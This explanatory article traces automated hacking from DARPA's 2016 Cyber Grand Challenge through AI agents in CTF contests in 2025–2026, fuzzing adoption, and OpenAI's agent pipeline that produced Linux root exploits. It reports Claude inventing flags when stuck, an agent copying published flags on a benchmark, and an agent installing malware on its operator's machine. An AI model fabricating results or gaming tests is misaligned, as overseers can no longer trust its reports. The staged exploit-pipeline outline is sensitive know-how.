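PPP, the winning team, copied several of Mayhem's patches, and other human teams did the same. Patches were public, but some teams hid backdoors in theirs so that they could attack anyone who copied them. PPP's members knew that Mayhem's patches had no backdoors, because its builders had considered the trick and decided it was too risky. The scores don't reflect that Mayhem's patches were good enough for the winners to use. Each copy also protected a rival, which reduced the benefit Mayhem got from its own patches.

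Another team, Shellphish, used its CGC machine alongside its human players and finished tenth. Rebert pointed out that a good result from such a mixed team is hard to judge, because it might be due to the people or to the system. The same problem affects most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

### Why players did not automate

LegitBS had been confident that technology from the CGC would be "a fixture in CTF from now on". Ned said people still played by hand because they had no reason to automate. Contest teams were mostly students and hobbyists, and automating a task took more effort than doing it by hand for a weekend. He was sure that much more of the game could be automated.

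The CGC's most lasting contribution to DEF CON CTF may have been the rule that patches are public. According to SRLabs' *competing at the def con ctf finals 2025* (2025), the rule still applied at the 2025 final, and teams still hid backdoors in their patches.

Language models let a player rent a general-purpose agent and connect it to ordinary hacking tools in a few hours. In one 2025 contest, a team spent 17 hours tuning instructions for existing agents and solved 19 of the 20 challenges.

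### Claude's seven contests

Most contests that language models entered were *jeopardy* contests, in which teams solve separate puzzles set by the organisers. Solving a puzzle reveals a secret text, the flag, which the player submits for points. This format is easier for a machine than the DEF CON final because nobody attacks it and it gets a clear yes or no for each flag it submits.

Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025, without saying which version it used. At PicoCTF, a contest for high-school pupils, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams. A researcher passed some of those challenges to it by hand. At an invitation-only contest for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and fell to 39th.

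Claude solved no challenges in the two hardest contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON final. About 70% of the human teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. DEF CON's *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), the summary of a talk about the project, mentions that Claude made up flags at PlaidCTF when it was stuck.

Two of the seven events were collegiate defence contests, in which student teams keep a company-like network running while professionals attack it. Claude came tenth of 28 in a regional qualifier, where the attackers went easier on it than on the students, and sixth of nine in the regional final. It could not log in to one server that showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation, which a person would have ignored, filled Claude's limited working memory. The system summarised the contents to make room, but the summary left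 out what Claude had been trying to do. Mayhem had failed on swapped addresses in much the same way.

### Palisade's two contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the abilities of AI systems, helped run a contest with 20 challenges in codebreaking and working out how programs function. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The best agent, CAI, finished in the top 5% of all teams.

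Shapira (2026) found in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that 403 teams had registered but only 158 solved anything. CAI came 20th, which puts it in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of those that solved something.

The same agents did much worse in a larger contest called Cyber Apocalypse. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th out of more than 8,000 teams, about half of which solved at least one challenge. The other agents solved between two and five. Some of the failure was due to missing tools, because many of the challenges required interacting with a remote machine and most of the agents had been built to work on files on their own computer. Palisade estimated that the agents had an even chance of solving a challenge that took the top human teams about 78 minutes.

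These live contests are better evidence than tests on old challenges, because the solutions to old challenges are on the internet. Shapira describes an experiment called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a standard collection of past challenges but only 6.3% of new ones in five live contests. When the experimenters gave one agent a web search tool, its score on the old collection nearly doubled, and the logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a published flag.

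### Agents overtake most players

By early 2026, agents were winning easy and medium-difficulty contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives a player's account of the annual contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. In 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, but it could solve only the easy challenges, and only one team came close to finishing. A year later, 16 teams solved every challenge. The top ten teams had fully automated the process, and most challenges were solved within minutes of their release.

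The player who wrote that account had come fifth in 2025, playing alone. In 2026 he ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a $100-a-month subscription and told it little more than "solve this". He estimated that without a model he would have come about 75th.

Veria Labs came first of 688 teams. Its system collected each new challenge and set several models to work on it at once. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini was quickest on the easiest challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slower but reasoned more deeply. Another model monitored them all and passed useful findings to any that were stuck. Sixteen teams tied on the maximum score, so speed decided their order, and a team could go faster by paying to run more agents.

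This comes close to a machine winning a human contest. However, Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, failed a few challenges that required researching people or places in public sources, so even the winners may have needed a person for those. The contest was also far below the level of DEF CON, with a first prize of $1,500.

Reports from smaller events describe similar results. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, the developer Qiushi reported that his own system, a group of Claude Opus and Sonnet agents, ran unattended for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362 teams. The abstract of *STRIATUM-CTF*, a paper on another agent system, reports that the system came first in a live competition.

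Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges, two or three of them near DEF CON level. While 95 people competed, they ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, testing four agent designs, each with three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second, and cost $96.32.

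That agent was chosen as the best of 12 after the results were in, whereas a real entrant would have had to choose one design beforehand. Its human opponents were also inexperienced. Of the 41 players who joined the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never played in such a contest.

Many of the study's participants who had AI help planned to work with the assistant step by step, but handed it whole challenges as time ran short. Afterwards they trusted it less than before, and blamed it for faulty reasoning and made-up facts. The researchers read 2,299 chat messages and concluded that the players were often the bottleneck, because they gave vague instructions and left out necessary details. An agent that wrote its own instructions and ran its own tools did better than most of the teams, which suggests that taking the human out of the process could improve results for beginners.

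### Where autonomous entrants still lost

Autonomous entrants did less well against strong teams. In April 2026 Anthropic entered a team of AI agents in the US national collegiate defence final. It came seventh of 11, although it had up to 32 agents and each student team had eight members. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that the agents had little help from Anthropic's staff.

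The attackers in that contest used AI too. Two professionals who focused on Anthropic's team gave much of the work to Claude Code. While one of them was out buying lunch, an agent found that a defending team had installed new software, looked up its default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Another attacker's agent tried to study malware by installing it on that attacker's own computer. The student teams faced different attackers, so the ranking is only a rough comparison.

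In July 2026 an AI system came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, a South Korean hacking contest, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). Only 20 teams had reached that final, from a qualifier with 3,333 participants, according to *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026). The machine was therefore near the bottom of a very strong group, as Mayhem had been.

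유 also reported that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. The system placed 18th, losing to people who were also using AI, so its rank is little evidence of how it would have done against people working without AI.

The table lists entrants that worked with little or no human help during play.

| Contest | Entrant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON final, August 2016 | Mayhem | 15th of 15 |
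| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | CAI | 20th of 403, 19 of 20 solved |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | CAI | 859th of over 8,000, 20 of 62 solved |
| DEF CON qualifier, April 2025 | Claude, version not stated | none solved |
| BearcatCTF, 2026 | Claude Opus and Sonnet agents | 20th of 362, 40 of 44 solved |
| Collegiate defence final, April 2026 | Anthropic's agents | 7th of 11 |
| Codegate final, July 2026 | "AI hacker" | 18th of about 20 |

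### Human teams with agents

In August 2026, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, published figures that seemed to favour humans. At its NeuroGrid contest, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

That contest took place in November 2025, before the models that swept BSidesSF, and the "AI teams" were people working with agents. By Shapira's count, 958 teams were human-only and 120 used AI. Comparing the top team from each group proves little, because the best of 958 is likely to beat the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally good on average.

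Across the whole field, however, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.7. The best AI-assisted teams also worked three to four times faster, but some weaker ones were slower than teams without AI because they followed an agent that kept repeating itself without making progress. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the advantage may have come from differences between the teams that chose it and those that didn't.

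Strong teams seem to have been the most likely to use AI agents in Hack The Box's main contest of 2026. Of the 54 teams that registered an agent, 17 were in the top 25. The agents' own accounts earned only 4.6% of the points, but many players probably submitted answers under their own names after getting help from a model, in which case this figure understates AI's influence.

### The DEF CON finals of 2025 and 2026

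In the DEF CON final in August 2025, players solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models were not much use for the others, according to Include Security. One of the programs that year was a three-megabyte binary that had no names in it and contained more than ten challenges.

By 2026, the rules of the DEF CON qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work. The number of teams had risen from 195 to 686 in a year. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an account of two of the challenges by a Brazilian team that came 28th.

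One challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network data, as if pigeons had carried it. People typed in the data by hand. The strip with an administrator's login code was missing, but one player realised that a checksum elsewhere in the data had been calculated partly from that code. The checksum could rule out nearly all of the 4.3 billion possible codes if the team knew every other character in the message, including the time the server had sent it, to the second. Two attempts failed because the time was wrong. A third player asked an agent to work out the time from other clues, and its answer led to the flag.

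The agents did not help with the other challenge, a radio recording. The story accompanying the puzzle implied that the signal contained student identity numbers, and the team wrongly assumed that it did. The agents tried a great many ways of decoding the signal based on that assumption, and none worked. In both cases people supplied the idea and machines did the exhaustive work, much as Brumley described.

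Twelve teams reached the final, held in Las Vegas from 7 to 9 August 2026. Blue Water, an alliance of several human teams, won with 578,103 points to 454,797 for the runner-up, 0x4b52, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine students and researchers on the winning team. *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선* (김, 2026) reported that 0x4b52 was a group of about 30 Koreans. Neither account mentions an autonomous entrant.

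The organisers had set tasks involving a computer architecture of their own design, a programming language made of bird emoji, and a web browser from 1994. Experienced players told Include Security that models do worst where they have little training material.

How much the finalists relied on agents is less clear. Georgia Tech credited the players in its account and didn't discuss AI tools. The Korean AI company Wrtn had announced that it would help a Korean finalist analyse vulnerabilities. The qualifier's rules permitted agents, so the leading teams probably used them. At another DEF CON contest that weekend, on hacking cars, a team from the security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) beat 83 others with what it called a combination of AI analysis and expert judgment.

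Walker's forecast that a machine would "soon" win the world series of hacking had not come true by December 2026, 12 years after he made it. But the 2026 contest was a poor test of the forecast, because a fully autonomous system can't qualify if organisers require people to lead the work. Models have also improved since August. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

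The anonymous observer who predicted in August 2015 that a machine would beat a human in seven to ten years was more accurate. In March 2025, within that period, agents beat most of the human teams in Palisade's first contest, but the best human hackers remained ahead.

### Contests change their rules

Organisers had used contests to teach beginners and find talented players, but contests are less useful for both now that automated teams succeed at the easier levels and fill the scoreboard. The security company OtterSec set aside $100,000 to address the problem, and its *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* argued that AI lets weak players score nearly as well as good ones. Only very hard challenges still tell them apart, which leaves newcomers with no obvious way to work up to that level.

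LakeCTF, run by students at the Swiss university EPFL, banned all use of AI in its final, and one of its founders told EPFL that players had welcomed the ban. Such a ban is easier to enforce in person than online. KalmarCTF instead let teams declare that they made little use of language models and ranked them on a separate scoreboard, according to sylvie's *ritsec 2026*. That scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to cheat. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division after finding that some teams used agents only because everyone else did.

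Others made the puzzles harder. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026) describes a final in Singapore in April 2026 where 50 players had six hours for five challenges that the organisers had designed to resist Claude Opus and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos. Holding the event in person allowed tasks that an online contest could not include.

A third group of organisers held separate contests for machines. At DEF CON in 2026, AI Village's *HalCTF* invited teams of up to five to build an autonomous hacker, package it in advance and enter it in the contest. Forty teams competed in the final of the South Korean government's AI hacking contest, whose winners received their awards on 2 December. 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, reported that one task in the final required teams to design and build agents that would solve security problems without help.

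## What was adopted after 2016

Between DARPA's two contests, companies and governments adopted only part of what the CGC systems had done. They used machines to search for flaws on a huge scale, mostly by fuzzing. Very few let a machine repair their software, and writing exploits remained largely manual work. In *Robot Hacking Games*, a review for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Cary (2021) called the excited press coverage of 2016 "half right". Organisations did use the technology, but as separate tools for finding flaws, and nobody was known to have a product that found, exploited and patched them.

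### Mayhem becomes a testing tool

ForAllSecure won $2 million in Las Vegas with a prototype built for DARPA's miniature operating system. It sought military customers before commercial ones. The company explained in *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* that new technology is expensive at first, so it needed buyers for whom a single flaw could put a mission at risk. Aircraft and ships also stay in service for decades, and their owners have to keep repairing old software because they can't discard it.

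Military units tested prototypes for more than three years. On 23 April 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, gave ForAllSecure a five-year contract. C4ISRNET (2020) listed four users: two Air Force cyber units, the Navy's Sea Systems Command and an Army research centre. It reported a contract value of $45 million, but ForAllSecure's press release (2020) says "up to $45 million". That figure is a limit on what the military could order over five years, so it doesn't show how much it spent.

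In 2016 Mayhem found flaws, patched them and decided when to use each patch. ForAllSecure learned from its early users to concentrate on finding flaws, and it estimated that turning each of the three abilities into a product would take years. By 2020 it was selling what its press release called a "next-generation fuzzing solution" for Linux programs in languages such as C, Go and Rust. The product kept the regression tests that Mayhem had used to check its own patches, and developers used them to check that their changes broke nothing.

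Mayhem found flaws in real software. In late 2019 David Haynes, a security engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, tested it on a program that resizes images. According to Simonite's *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*, Mayhem produced a picture of grey and black pixels that Haynes would not share because doing so would be a security risk. SoS-VO's summary of the article, also titled *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, lists flaws in the control software of a passenger plane and in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices. Brumley described the tool there as a way to make human experts more productive without replacing them.

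The company stayed small. According to The Stack, it raised $21 million in 2022, bringing its total funding to $36 million, and its customers included Cloudflare and Deloitte. It changed its name to Mayhem Security. On 4 November 2025, Bugcrowd (2025) announced that it had bought the firm. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* reported that all 11 employees moved to Bugcrowd.

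Neither company disclosed the price. Bugcrowd told SecurityWeek that the purchase had nearly doubled Bugcrowd's valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion (SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*). An 11-person company seems unlikely to account for that increase alone. Bugcrowd mainly arranges for outside human hackers to test its customers' software, and it promised to combine their work with automation from Mayhem, whose machine had won the CGC.

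### Whose code became public

In July 2016, Mike Walker responded to fears of misuse by saying that DARPA required the teams to publish their code. Shellphish published its code within weeks of the final. Help Net Security's *Open sourced* described the release as "both incomplete and jumbled", and Shellphish itself warned of "an absurd amount of components". The system was spread over more than 30 separate collections of code. In January 2017, Shellphish wrote that no other team had yet decided to open its whole system.

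DARPA published much of the material from the contest. The archive kept by MIT Lincoln Laboratory holds the test programs, the teams' submissions and the scores. Anyone can study the exploits and patches that Mayhem submitted, but not the system that wrote them.

Other teams released components. Trail of Bits put its fuzzer and symbolic execution engine online, and Carnegie Mellon gave away the platform that Mayhem's builders had used to analyse binaries. Mayhem itself remained a patented commercial product. Walker's statement held for the third-placed system and parts of others, but not for the winner. DARPA came much closer in its second contest, where, according to AIxCC, all seven finalists agreed to release their systems.

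Publishing the code had less effect than either Walker or his critics expected. A source told Cary that one team at a Chinese contest in 2017 simply copied code published by a CGC participant, and lost. The code was probably Mechanical Phish, since only Shellphish had released a whole system by the start of that year. Mechanical Phish's most useful legacy may be angr, a free toolkit for analysing binaries, which Shellphish greatly improved during the contest.

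In November 2019, the investment firm Five Points Capital bought GrammaTech, which had built the runner-up Xandra with the University of Virginia. Cary cites the sale as an example of competitors selling their systems to cybersecurity firms. But the announcement Cary cites describes a purchase of the whole software company, which had other business, so the sale is poor evidence of demand for Xandra.

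Deep Red, the fourth-placed team from the defence contractor Raytheon, had relied on Trail of Bits for much of its bug finding. Trail of Bits had entered the qualifier with a system called Cyberdyne, failed to reach the final, and then supplied Deep Red with an improved version. Cyberdyne's later use is the best documented of any component in the contest, because its builders wrote candidly about what they had to do to make it work on ordinary software.

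### Fuzzing as a free service

The most widely adopted automation was Google's OSS-Fuzz, which did not come from the CGC. Google launched it on 1 December 2016, four months after the final, and had developed it over several years with an industry programme that supports essential open-source software (Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016)). A project's maintainers, who may be volunteers or companies, write its harnesses. Google's computers fuzz the project continuously and report crashes to the maintainers.

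After five months the service was running ten trillion test inputs a day. It had found 33 security flaws in the office suite LibreOffice and 25 in PCRE2, a library for matching text patterns, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). The totals grew quickly:

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 found | 264 potential |
| January 2021 | 375 | over 25,000 found | not stated |
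| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 identified and fixed | over 8,900 identified and fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 identified and fixed | over 13,000 identified and fixed |

In January 2021, the front page of Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project gave the number of bugs found. By February 2023, Google was instead counting bugs that the service had "helped identify and fix", and it used the same wording in May 2025. The earlier total presumably included some bugs that hadn't yet been fixed, so the small rise between 2021 and 2023 doesn't mean that the search had slowed down.

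OSS-Fuzz found bugs automatically, but people still wrote the fixes. They fixed a larger share than Debian's maintainers, who by 2016 had fixed only about 2% of the bugs from Mayhem's scan. Debian's maintainers had not asked for those reports, whereas projects in OSS-Fuzz had signed up for testing and chosen which code to expose to it, so they had reason to care about the results.

Microsoft had tried to sell a similar service, Microsoft Security Risk Detection. Customers uploaded programs to its cloud, where a tool called SAGE searched them with a form of symbolic execution. Microsoft closed the service on 25 June 2020, explaining that the industry was moving from occasional audits by specialists to continuous testing by developers, and that free tools now drove modern fuzzing. It cited a 2020 survey of C++ programmers in which 37% used fuzzing together with sanitizers. Respondents to such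 surveys are probably keener on tools than most programmers, but even half that share would be a lot.

That September Microsoft (2020) released a free replacement, OneFuzz, which it also later archived. According to the developers' notice, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, OneFuzz had become a major internal platform at Microsoft, and the team was too small to serve outside users as well. Measuring adoption by the market for such services would therefore miss Microsoft's growing use of fuzzing on its own products.

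### From DECREE to Linux

One explanation for the slow uptake of complete systems is that DECREE was too unlike real computers. It had only seven system calls, which did not support files or many other features that ordinary programs rely on.

Trail of Bits got around this by rebuilding Linux programs for DECREE rather than rebuilding Cyberdyne for Linux (Goodman and Dinaburg, *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, 2018). The team gathered the source code of a program and everything it depended on, compiled it all into one file, and linked that file to a substitute for the standard Linux library. When the program requested something DECREE lacked, the substitute usually either falsely reported success or reported that the feature didn't exist. A few requests needed more care, such as those for the time, because the clock could not run backwards.

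In August 2016, the month of the CGC final, the team used this method for what it believes was the first paid automated security audit. Mozilla's fund for open-source security commissioned the audit of zlib, a compression library found in almost every device connected to the internet. Cyberdyne found no memory errors, but a partner's verification software found code whose effect the C language leaves undefined, which can cause bugs later.

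Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this result because many people had already inspected zlib. They concluded that the code they assessed was very unlikely to contain memory errors. The evidence for this is stronger for some parts of the code than for others, since the tests ran 98% of the lines in a file that builds decompression tables, where earlier flaws had occurred, but only 44% of the lines in the main compression file.

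The audit shows that a small Linux library could be ported to DECREE within weeks. Programs with graphics or memory shared between processes were much harder to port, and some could never run on DECREE. Porting also required source code, so Cyberdyne could no longer test programs that only their makers could compile.

ForAllSecure took longer to build a proper Linux product. It called version 0.4 of Mayhem "terrible in more than one dimension" and was happy with version 1.4, in 2020. The difference between DECREE and real systems accounts for a delay of a few years. It explains less about why patching was adopted less than the other parts of CGC systems, because every part had to be adapted from DECREE to real systems.

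### Too many paths, and help from strangers

Path explosion was a deeper problem for symbolic execution, because real programs contain far more branches than the CGC's services did. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017), a paper by some of Shellphish's members, describes further difficulties. A solver may never finish if the conditions on a path are too complicated, and conditions that a program has already checked can block later progress.

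Suppose a program reads a number as text and later runs different code if the number is above 100. The fuzzer has tried "7". On that path, the program read one digit and stopped, so the analysis requires the input to be a single digit. When the analysis reaches the later check, it looks for a one-digit number above 100 and finds none, whereas a person would type "101".

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues extended Mechanical Phish to collect such inputs from people. It sent small tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do short jobs for pay. Each worker saw a brief description of a program, examples of earlier sessions and a list of messages that nobody had yet made the program print. The task was to use the program in a way that ran previously unreached parts of its code. The fuzzer then made thousands of variations on what the worker typed. Mechanical Phish controlled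 the whole process, including which tasks to send out and how to use the answers.

The researchers tested the system on 85 CGC programs. Just over 300 untrained workers took part, along with five computer science students. Across all the experiments, the researchers spent about $2,000 on the workers and collected 21,268 different inputs, at roughly nine cents each.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code run |
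|---|---|---|
| Untrained workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Fuzzing alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

The workers alone reached slightly more code than the fuzzer but caused no crashes, because people rarely crash a program by using it sensibly. Their inputs became useful once the fuzzer began mutating them. The workers helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did, although symbolic execution was the most sophisticated technique in the CGC systems.

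Two examples show why. One program took pizza orders and made customers choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. The workers reached 52% of its code, and the automated methods reached 19%. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words. Its greeting was depressing, and the workers used it to guess what sort of word to try. A fuzzer that started from their guesses found the flaw within an hour, while one that started from the machine's inputs did not.

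The choice of programs favoured human help. The researchers took 85 of DARPA's 250 programs because a person could use them by typing text, so people would help less with software that processes compressed data or network packets. People added nothing to fuzzing on the six programs that required technical knowledge but had little meaning for a human user, whereas symbolic execution crashed two more of them. The researchers also counted crashes, and turning a crash into an exploit takes much more work.

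The experiment still shows that the CGC systems lacked everyday knowledge, such as what a pizza is. Mechanical Phish could not have gained this knowledge by running on more computers, but an average internet user could supply it for a few cents. Eight years later, the AIxCC finalists got it from language models.

DARPA drew a similar conclusion. In April 2018, 20 months after a final that had banned human help, it announced Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), a programme to combine human and computer work. According to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018), the programme's manager, Dustin Fraze, got the idea while watching Shellphish compete at DEF CON with the help of Mechanical Phish.

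The announcement, DARPA's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018), stated that finding one vulnerability still took experts hundreds or thousands of hours. It added that automated tools could handle only a few types of flaw without human help, because they could not interpret what programs meant. DARPA planned 42 months of work. Some teams would study how expert hackers reason. Others would build tools that detected when they lacked information, requested it from a person in a suitable form, and used the answer to find and patch flaws. The remaining teams would set the tests and try to pass the results on to government or industry.

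The limits of symbolic execution help explain why OSS-Fuzz grew on plain fuzzing and why autonomous systems struggled with complicated software. But these limits apply to finding flaws, which is the only job that organisations handed over to machines.

### Preparing each program

Before a machine can test a program, someone has to get the program to compile in the right way and write code that feeds it inputs. The CGC systems didn't have to do this work because DARPA delivered every service ready to run.

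In the zlib audit, Trail of Bits could not automate the work of preparing the software for testing. Some software will not build with a different compiler, and most projects have peculiarities that need human attention. A library is harder to test than a complete program because it has many entry points, and only its documentation explains how to use them. One zlib file had 0% coverage only because none of the team's harnesses called it. Goodman and Dinaburg thought that writing good harnesses for a shared library required a thorough understanding of the software.

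OSS-Fuzz left this work to the people who knew the software best, and from 2017 Google paid projects to do it. The service therefore covered only projects with willing maintainers, and only the code for which somebody had written a harness.

Google started using language models to write harnesses in 2023. By November 2024, these harnesses had extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects, according to The Hacker News (2024). They exposed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it.

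Harnesses also have bugs, which can make a poorly tested program appear well tested. In a 2026 audit of 586 harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, FuzzingBrain proposed 53 corrections. The projects had merged or the auditors had verified 45 of them. One correction uncovered a 25-year-old error in OpenSSL that the faulty harness had hidden.

Preparation work best explains how fast automated bug finding spread. Mayhem had scanned more than 30,000 off-the-shelf Debian programs in a single study. OSS-Fuzz, which needs someone to write harnesses for each project, had reached 850 projects by February 2023, a little over six years after its launch.

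### Patches that nobody would install

Organisations adopted automatic patching much less than automatic bug finding, and Cary and ForAllSecure gave conflicting reasons. Cary wrote in 2021 that the technology was not trustworthy enough. ForAllSecure wrote in 2020 that the world was not ready for fully autonomous patching, "not for tech reasons, but for legal reasons". Lawyers had told the company that customers who let Mayhem alter a product might break the licence agreement or lose their right to the maker's support.

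ForAllSecure had an interest in blaming the lawyers, and its evidence was what it called initial market research. The results of the 2016 final support Cary, since Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 22% of its patches for very small programs. But the legal problem was also real. Because Mayhem patched binaries, even a perfect patch would have changed another company's product without its consent.

The legal obstacle largely disappears when a machine proposes a change to a program's own developers, who can accept or reject it, and trust becomes the main difficulty. Google began attaching machine-written patches to OSS-Fuzz reports in July 2026, almost ten years after the service started. The patches come from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, and cover only memory errors in C and C++ programs.

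*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the precautions. The system compiles each patch, checks that it stops the crash and runs the project's tests. During the trial period, a Google engineer then reviews the patch, and the maintainers still decide whether to use it. Projects can opt out, and those that restrict AI-written code receive no patches. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received floods of AI-generated patches that took more time to review than they saved.

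Ordinary software companies had little reason to pay for automatic exploitation, because a developer with a crash and the source code can usually fix the flaw without a working exploit. The likely customers were governments and criminals, who don't publish what they use. Cary reported that most exploit writing still needed manual work in 2021, but a system that automated it in secret would not appear in public sources.

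DARPA continued to fund the research but split it into separate programmes. Cary lists three American programmes: CHESS; Assured Micropatching, for small, reliable patches; and Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems, for acting against hostile networks. Unlike the CGC, none required teams to combine all the parts and compete in public.

### Who had a reason to pay

Goodman and Dinaburg blamed much of software's insecurity on economics. Buyers could not tell secure software from insecure, so makers earned nothing extra for testing their products well. They imagined labels certifying that an automated audit had covered 99.99% of a program's branches. If customers began choosing products by such measures, there would "finally be an economic reward for writing software securely".

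The tools' history is consistent with this view. A charitable fund paid for the zlib audit, Google made OSS-Fuzz free, and ForAllSecure started with the military because it doubted that others would pay enough. Microsoft closed the service it had been selling. Still, weak sales don't prove weak demand when a good free alternative exists. The growth of OSS-Fuzz shows that many projects wanted testing if someone else paid for it.

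China provides a partial test, because its government gave organisations a reason to develop the technology whether or not customers would buy it. Mayhem had briefly led two human teams at DEF CON. Xu Guibao, who worked at a government think tank and helped write national plans for AI, called this the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that spring. After the final, the Chinese technology company Huawei phoned and emailed American researchers in the hope of acquiring their technology, as CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners* reported.

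China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in 2017, with 22 teams and a stage that copied the coloured lights of DARPA's. The three foreign teams came from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won. Cary writes that it beat a CGC finalist, but the evidence in the endnote is weaker than that claim. No CGC entrant had the American team's name, and Cary linked the team to the contest through the CV of a professor who probably led it.

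By 2021 China had held at least seven such competitions, or a dozen including preliminary rounds. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which runs intelligence operations, helped supervise the first. Military institutions ran more of the later ones. Prizes were about $50,000, less than it costs to employ one American researcher on the problem. Universities and companies entered anyway, because the Communist Party had made automated hacking part of its plan to turn China into a "cyber powerhouse".

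Even so, Cary concluded that nobody in China had yet assembled a complete system, and expected fuzzers and exploit generators to advance separately there too. The 2021 contest included a category in which an automated system supported two human players, much like the partnership CHESS was studying. China did not have the shortage of buyers seen in the United States, yet its progress was not visibly faster. This suggests that technical limits were a bigger obstacle than a lack of buyers, though the evidence is thin because the Chinese state would have good reason to hide a working system. Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, noted how few details were available, and had not known about the contests until Cary described them.

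Cary and Schneier both thought public contests were valuable because, unlike separate research programmes, they forced teams to make all the components work together against opponents. Cary recommended new American competitions with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses. DARPA announced AIxCC two years later.

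## Finding and fixing flaws in real software, 2025 and 2026

The systems in the 2025 AIxCC final found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, in ten projects. In October 2026 OpenAI searched the Linux kernel alone and found 948 flaws of one serious kind. Its agents wrote a working exploit and a proposed patch for each. The run and its analysis took ten days, and by the end Linux had fixes for 61 of the flaws.

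Mike Walker had expected machines to speed up the discovery and repair of flaws together. By late 2026, a company with a good model could find flaws in ordinary software much faster than the software's maintainers could deal with them.

### 948 ways to become root

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices for every other program. OpenAI looked for *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone with limited access to a computer, such as a student with an account on a university server, take over as its administrator, called "root" in Linux. An intruder from the internet would need another way into the computer before using one of these flaws.

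OpenAI used a model specialised in cybersecurity and divided the work among several groups of agents. The stages below come from Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

1. Scout agents picked the parts of the kernel most worth searching. They narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code.
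2. Analyst agents read those lines and flagged suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents started virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and tried to trigger each suspected flaw inside them.
4. Exploit agents tried to use each confirmed flaw to become root. The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on, including one that shuffles memory addresses.
5. Agents drafted patches, and people reviewed the results.

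Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents also produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information without giving control.

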